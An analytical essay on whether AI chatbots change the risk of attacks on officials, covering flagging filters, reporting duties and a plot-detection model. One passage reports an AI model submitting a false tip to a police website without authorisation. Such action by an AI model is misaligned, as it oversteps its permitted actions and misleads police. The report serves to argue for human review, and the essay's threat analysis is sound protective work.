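The weakest assumption is that reviewers can dismiss 99% of the harmless people the filter flags, because those people resemble planners in some way. The million would include crime novelists, people with intrusive thoughts that horrify them, and many people furious with an ex-husband or a prime minister. If reviewers could dismiss only 90% of the harmless people flagged, the final list would hold 2,000 harmless people and 80 planners, or one planner in 26. The number of planners matters as much. With ten instead of 100, even reviewers who dismissed 99% would send the police 200 harmless people and eight planners.

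The numbers would be even worse for attacks on officials alone, because such attackers are rare. A company cannot sensibly build a separate filter for them, so it has to look for planned violence in general and identify the target later.

There is little real data on mistakes. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against its bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700, or about one in 30. Most banned users did not appeal, and the bans were for many different reasons, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a filter for violence is wrong. Anthropic can reverse a mistaken ban by restoring the account, but nobody can undo a police visit prompted by a mistaken report.

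### Questions that shorten the list

A filter reacts mainly to what someone wrote, so review works only if the reviewer asks, as threat assessors do, what the person is doing and whether that behavior is changing.

Two hypothetical users both write that they want a certain councillor dead. The first has written much the same after every council meeting for two years, between questions about recipes and his daughter's homework, and has never shown interest in where the councillor goes. The second first mentioned her three weeks ago, after he lost an appeal. Since then he has asked about her most nights, has begun to compare himself with earlier attackers, and no longer mentions the friends he used to complain about. The second user should go to the deeper investigation, even if the first user's language is uglier.

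A reviewer reading a chat log can use many of the questions that Borum, Fein and colleagues listed for assessors in 1999. The reviewer can look for a recent loss, a particular target, an interest in past attackers, steps towards an attack, and hopelessness. The log also shows how quickly these signs are growing, whereas a worried relative can rarely date them.

Other questions can't be answered from a log, such as whether people close to the user are worried or whether his actions match his words. In Florida, that information came from the woman's saved messages. With officials, the nearest equivalent is the office's file of hostile letters. If the second man has also written to the councillor nine times since his appeal, his case is much more serious. A protective unit could find this out in an afternoon, but OpenAI has no way to. This is a reason to send some cases to specialists before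 they look urgent, with enough information for them to search their own files and without requesting an arrest.

The chatbot's replies also matter while a reviewer decides whether to report a conversation. An experienced assessor who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for Mother Jones stressed that young attackers are often deeply ambivalent, and that somebody should ask them what is wrong and urge them to tell an adult. A reply like that may calm the person, and their response may give the reviewer better information than any classifier could.

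### The dispute over a duty to warn

Much of the argument about when to report a conversation is based on a case about a therapist. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist there that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who finds that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other states adopted some version of the rule, though some permit a warning without requiring it.

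American law on AI companies is currently roughly like the law in those permissive states. The Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency but does not require it to, as 虎嗅网 points out.

The first argument for a duty to report is that it could protect potential victims. If a company's staff believe a user is going to kill somebody, it is hard to see why telling the police should be optional. A rule would also stop each company from setting its own threshold in private and changing it after a disaster. In the Florida case, a referral reached someone whom nobody else was going to report.

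Privacy advocates object that a duty to report conversations implies a duty to monitor them. *OpenAI faces pressure after Canadian shooting* (2026) quotes an analysis that warns against simply requiring companies to monitor private conversations and pass them to the police. The experts it cites would rather make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes they have suffered. Furious private talk about politicians is also common and mostly lawful, and a government that received the names of everyone who engaged in it could use them against its critics. A company should therefore apply the same reporting threshold to a plan against a minister as to a plan against a former girlfriend.

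Police visits can also do harm. In the example above, police would visit 200 harmless people because of something they typed. Some would be ill, some would own guns, and a few visits could end with someone hurt. Sending a plain-clothes officer with a mental health worker lowers that risk, but many places have no such team.

The hardest objection to reporting is that people may stop confiding. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states as they adopted duties to warn for therapists, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that dangerous patients said less, or that therapists avoided them. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so a comparison of states cannot settle the matter, but the finding is a serious reason not to assume that more reporting must save lives. The man in Florida presumably wrote so freely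 because he thought nobody was reading. If publicity about reporting led a fifth of the planners in the example to stop sharing their plans, the final list would lose 16 of its 80 planners. Harmless people who need to talk about violent thoughts might stop talking too.

Deciding whether to report a conversation is harder for an AI company than for a therapist in some ways and easier in others. A therapist knows the patient, can ask a follow-up question and will see him again next week, while a company has a billion users it doesn't know and a few minutes for each. But the company has every word the user typed, and it has no long relationship of trust to protect.

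The NYU Center on Tech Policy proposes a middle course in *Between 988 and 911*, named after the US crisis line and emergency number. Companies would have to adopt, publish and follow a policy on violent users, but would have no general duty to monitor. A human reviewer would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies would decide how to handle concerning conversations that are not clearly illegal, and the crisis line could take some cases in which the user is in distress.

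This is probably the right form for a law, and it would make the companies' decisions much easier to examine. But it might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's reviewers concluded in June 2025 that the danger was not imminent, and a law that required companies to report only imminent danger would have let them decide not to report it. So the real disagreement is about cases below the threshold for calling the police, where most future attackers will be for most of the time they spend planning.

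A lower threshold for reporting is easier to defend when the first response is a call from someone the user trusts. OpenAI has one tool that could work this way and has announced another. It may notify parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's if reviewers find signs of acute distress, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Both would involve the kind of people whose reports have stopped attacks before. Neither was designed for threats of violence, though, and anyone who receives such a message would need to know whom to call next.

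### Models that send reports themselves

An episode from July 2026 is a good reason not to let a model contact the police directly, even to save time. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed it, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

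The case shows that a system able to fill in web forms can send false information to detectives without anyone at the company noticing for weeks. It isn't evidence of how well a model would judge danger, because the model was not trying to protect anybody from one of its users. In the worked example, a filter that sent its own reports would send a million of them. Human reviewers are slow and make mistakes, but they check flagged conversations before the police receive them, and a named person should sign each referral.

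### Conversations no company can see

None of this applies to an open-weight model on the user's own computer. After an attack, the only copy of the conversation may be on a device in the attacker's home. Some companies host open-weight models for customers and can choose to keep records.

Nobody has published a count of attackers who use such models. Most attackers known to have used a chatbot used ChatGPT, including the men in Las Vegas and at Florida State University, the shooter in Tumbler Ridge and, according to Mother Jones, the boy in Finland. Tech Against Terrorism likewise found almost no sign of extremist groups using the models it tested in October, and a popular app is the easiest choice for most people.

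Still, the public cases probably undercount planners who use models that run on their own computers. OpenAI can search its records for a suspect's name, as it did after both shootings, and then tell the police what it found. Use of a model at home becomes public only if somebody examines the computer, recognises the software and thinks it worth mentioning. The share of planners who use such models will presumably grow as the models become easier to install and more people read about arrests like the one in Florida. In the worked example, if 30 of the 100 planners used one, the final list would fall from 80 to 56 even if nobody made a mistake.

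Users who switch to avoid reviewers are thinking ahead, which may make them more dangerous, while people who are confused, impulsive or desperate for company will mostly stay with the app they know. Police could partly check this by recording, whenever they search the devices of an attacker or serious subject, which model he used and whether a company hosted it.

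## Combining the stages into one estimate

In a single plot, a chatbot could save the plotter some weeks of planning, replace a friend who would have called the police, and leave a record that a company can read. To weigh these effects against each other, we need to measure them all in one unit, and the most useful one for protectors is the chance that a plotter reaches the target without anyone noticing in time.

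### The model in words

Each week on the path, there is some chance that somebody will notice the plot. For each stage, we multiply this weekly rate by the number of weeks the stage lasts, then add the results. The total, which we call exposure, is the number of times we would expect someone to notice the plot if it ran its full course.

An exposure of 0.9 means slightly less than one notice per plot on average. Some plots would attract two or three and others none, and the chance of none is exp(−0.9), or 41%. A plotter whom nobody has noticed by then may still have to get past guards, so the last step is to multiply by the chance of passing the checkpoint:

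Chance of going unnoticed = exp(−(sum over stages of weekly rate × weeks)) × chance of passing the checkpoint

*Defense in Depth* (2019) uses the same expression for the chance that defenders discover an attacker working through one layer of protection.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that planning takes ten weeks with a 5% weekly rate of notice, and acquisition takes four weeks at 10%, because practical preparations are easier to see. Total exposure is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the chance of going unnoticed through both stages is e^-0.9, or about 41%. If half of those who remain pass the checkpoint, about 20% of those who began planning get through.

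| What changes | Exposure | Pass the checkpoint | Go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 50% | 20% |
| Planning takes five weeks | 0.65 | 50% | 26% |
| Planning takes five weeks, and a chat provider notices at 5% a week | 0.90 | 50% | 20% |
| Planning takes ten weeks, but there is no checkpoint | 0.90 | 100% | 41% |

Halving the planning time lets about six more plotters in 100 through, while losing the checkpoint lets through 20 more. Even a tool that eliminated planning time would raise the share who get through only to 34%, because plotters would still have to get the means and pass the guards. So a lost detection point can matter more than saved weeks. A new detection point, such as the chat provider, can also offset a shorter path. Here it cancels the time saving exactly, because it doubles the rate at which plotters are noticed during the remaining five weeks.

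This conclusion depends on how long the plot takes. At 5% a week, halving the planning time does more damage than losing this checkpoint if planning would otherwise take more than about 28 weeks, and some attackers plan for much longer. At 2% a week, the threshold is about 69 weeks.

The estimate also depends on the official. For a councillor with no guards, it starts at 41% and rises to 52% if planning time is halved. Shorter planning raises her risk more than a guarded minister's, but a drone that can fly past checkpoints doesn't add to it, because she has no checkpoints.

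### How the invented numbers compare with real plots

Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, studied 35 plots to attack Americans between September 2001 and June 2011. Twenty-eight ended in arrests, and the other seven (20%) ended in an attack or an attempt, though several of those seven failed. The match with the invented 20% is a coincidence.

His data are more useful for checking the weekly rates. He could date 30 of the plots and estimated an average length of 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days. That is roughly one arrest per 48 weeks of plotting, or about 2% a week. With 2% in both stages of the example, 38% of plotters would go unnoticed. Halving the planning time would raise this to 42%, and losing the checkpoint would raise it to 76%. If plotters are really noticed this rarely, saving weeks matters even less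 than the worked example suggests.

Kaplan also found that a constant weekly rate fits badly. A two-phase model, in which plotters first choose a target and method and then arrange and carry out the attack, fitted clearly better. In that model a plot seldom ends in its first weeks, and its weekly chance of ending rises over time. Losing a week at the beginning therefore hurts protectors less than losing one at the end, and most of the reading that a chatbot speeds up probably comes near the beginning.

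The share of plots that police foil is an unreliable basis for the model's numbers because it depends heavily on what researchers count. Zoschak and Keneally (2026), in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, list 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots, so police or others stopped 47%. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S* gives 42.3% for 2023 to 2025, from a much larger database at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) gives 68% for terrorist plots by adults and 97% for plots involving a minor.

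Zoschak and Keneally left out an estimated 100 to 500 school threats because they knew too little about them. If all of those had been real plots that somebody stopped, the share of plots foiled would rise from 47% to between 78% and 93%, even though protectors would have been no better at their work.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats noticing a plot as the same as stopping it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which concerns computer security, states that the time to detection plus the time to an effective response must be shorter than the time to harm. If it took four weeks to act on a report, nothing that people noticed during acquisition would help, and the share in the example would rise from 20% to 30%. The Ohio mother's call led to a hospital admission the same evening. OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack but told nobody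 outside the company, so noticing it did not help prevent the attack.

The evidence mostly suggests that hurried attackers fail less often, so a higher failure rate probably would not offset the effect of a shorter path. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) examined 504 American plots and found that those with shorter planning and fewer preparatory acts were more likely to succeed.

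This may only reflect that simple attacks take less time. According to IUPUI, an Indiana university, 56% of the most sophisticated attacks involved six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15% of the least sophisticated, and sophisticated plots failed more often. Software that speeds up an elaborate plan does not make it simple, and might even lead someone to choose a plan that gives other people more to notice.

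The chances of detection at different points are also linked. A man who hides his plans from his sister probably hides them from his colleagues too. Suppose half of all plotters are careless, with an exposure of 1.6, and half are secretive, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is still 0.9, but the share who go unnoticed rises from 20% to 26%, as much as if everyone had halved their planning time. A chat provider's help with detection is also uneven. If half of the plotters ran a model on their own computers, the provider in the example would lower the share who go unnoticed only from 26% to 23%.

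The detection points also share staff. Kaplan's earlier work, *Terror Queues*, models agents who are unavailable for new plots while they work on old ones, and it includes the case where some plots are fake. IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* reports that, under this approach, doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80% to 89%. A company that sends the police hundreds of harmless names adds a detection point but slows down the others.

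Finally, some plotters give up. Kaplan's data exclude them because an abandoned plot leads to no arrest or attack. If 3% of plotters gave up each week, the share who reach the target unnoticed would be 13% with ten weeks of planning and 20% with five. That is a rise of about half, compared with just over a quarter if nobody gives up. A shorter planning period leaves less time for the plotter to get a job, lose his nerve or talk to someone, and this may be the most serious harm from a faster path.

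### If more people start

Everything so far concerns people already on the path, but the number of attacks also depends on how many people start. With the original numbers, about 20 of 100 plotters go unnoticed. If AI raised the number of plotters to 125, 25 would go unnoticed, nearly as many as if it halved everyone's planning time. If it did both, 33 would go unnoticed.

Adding the chat provider would lower the number of attacks from 33 to 25, still above the original 20. A provider can make up for the weeks that AI saves its own users, but it would have to notice a larger share of plotters to make up for an increase in their number. If AI saved no time and the provider noticed plotters at a rate of 5% a week for ten weeks, 12 in 100 would go unnoticed. The number who start could then rise by almost two-thirds before attacks exceeded the original number.

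The number of additional people who might start on the path to an attack is the least certain part of the estimate, whether they start because AI makes planning easier or because chatbots have hardened their grievances.

AI can also raise the number by being what people are angry about. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage describes two attacks from April 2026, neither of which required help from a chatbot. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Four days later, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive.

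Veilleux-Lepage raises the objection that hundreds of millions of people have such worries about AI, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over them. He answers that grievance is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. That is reasonable, though it doesn't help an assessor predict the number of attackers. Still, attacks on American politicians and judges averaged about one a year in the two decades to 2015, so a handful of additional attackers would be a large proportional increase. No safeguard in a chatbot would prevent that increase. Local officials who approve data centres may need some of the attention that threat assessors now give to judges.

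### The stages side by side

The effects below are for a person acting alone in a country at peace.

| Stage | What AI or hardware changes | Detection point at risk | Detection point gained | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance and ideation | An agreeable chatbot may harden a grievance in isolated, suicidal or deluded people, and may calm others | The friend or relative who would have heard the remark | Conversations on a company's servers | Weak, even on the direction |
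| Research | Scattered facts are quicker to gather, though attackers seldom lacked them | The colleague, clerk or neighbour who gets an odd question | Questions typed into a hosted service | Moderate that the effect is small |
| Planning | Software makes up for poor organisation in a minority | The person, or the informant, whom the plotter asks for know-how | A written plan that a reviewer could read | Weak, since nobody has measured uplift |
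| Acquisition | Very little so far, though agents can place orders | The seller, and later perhaps the household | An order beside a stated grievance in an agent's log | Moderate that the effect is small |
| Approach | A machine could go in the attacker's place | The checkpoint | Drone detection, and people who see the pilot practise | Moderate for today, weak for the coming years |

Zoschak and Keneally's list fits the last row. Of the 74 incidents it includes for 2025, only one involved a drone, and eight targeted public officials.

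Turning ratings such as "small" into numbers for the model is guesswork. For the middle estimate, suppose AI saves one of the ten planning weeks and lowers the weekly chance of being noticed during planning from 5% to 4.5%, because some plotters confide in a chatbot instead of a person. AI providers notice and report another 0.5% a week, a low rate because many never see the conversation and those that do report few users. Acquisition and the checkpoint stay the same, and 5% more people start. Of every 105 who start, about 22 would go unnoticed, compared with 20 of every 100 before. That is a rise of about a tenth, or one additional attack on an American politician or judge every ten years.

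Less favourable guesses give a much worse result. If planning time halved, the weekly rate fell to 4%, providers noticed nothing and 20% more people started, the figure would be 33. If AI saved only one week, no more people started, no confidants were lost and providers noticed at a rate of 2% a week, it would be 18, which is lower than without AI. The ratings are compatible with any of these figures. The middle one is the best single guess, and at most a small increase looks more likely than a decrease.

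This estimate could change fastest at the checkpoint. If one plotter in ten could send a machine to the target without passing a guard, and the machine worked as well as a person, the middle figure would rise from 22 to about 25. That change alone would add as much harm as all the others in the middle estimate combined.

### Mistakes that spoil the estimate

Most of the errors that assessors and commentators make here come from putting a number in the wrong place.

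- The commonest is to count AI use as AI effect. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports a notable rise in plots whose planners used AI, but ordinary use rose too. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2025 review by David Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI supplied something difficult to get by other means.

- Another is to read a chatbot test as a forecast. The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* found that all three platforms it tested gave detailed information on every topic, and also that ordinary research would probably have turned up the same information. The first finding concerns safeguards, and a company should act on it. Only the second bears on how many attacks to expect.

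- Two tests do not make a trend. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which chatbots gave relevant answers to 30% of prompts about planning attacks, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure for late 2025 was about three-quarters. Chatbots may or may not have become more compliant in between. The two teams used different prompts, different platforms and different definitions of a helpful answer.

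- Some people count the same effect twice. Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of AI capabilities appears in several of their pathways, so treating those as separate risks overstates the total. In the model above, an assessor who shortens the planning time because chatbots organise plans, and then adds new starters for the same reason, should check that the starters really are additional people.

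- Rates of notice do not transfer from one kind of plot to another. START (2017), on jihadist plots, found that early government intervention was the usual way an investigation began, while family tip-offs started only three. A man with a grudge against a family court judge is probably on nobody's watch list. If anyone notices him it will be his brother or the court clerk, and an assessor should set the rate by asking how often he sees them.

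- The average effect is a poor guide to the person in front of the assessor. For a man who lives alone, wants to die and talks to a companion app every night, the assessor should throw away the middle estimate, work out which of his detection points still exist, and try to add one, even if it is only a neighbour who agrees to ring when something changes.
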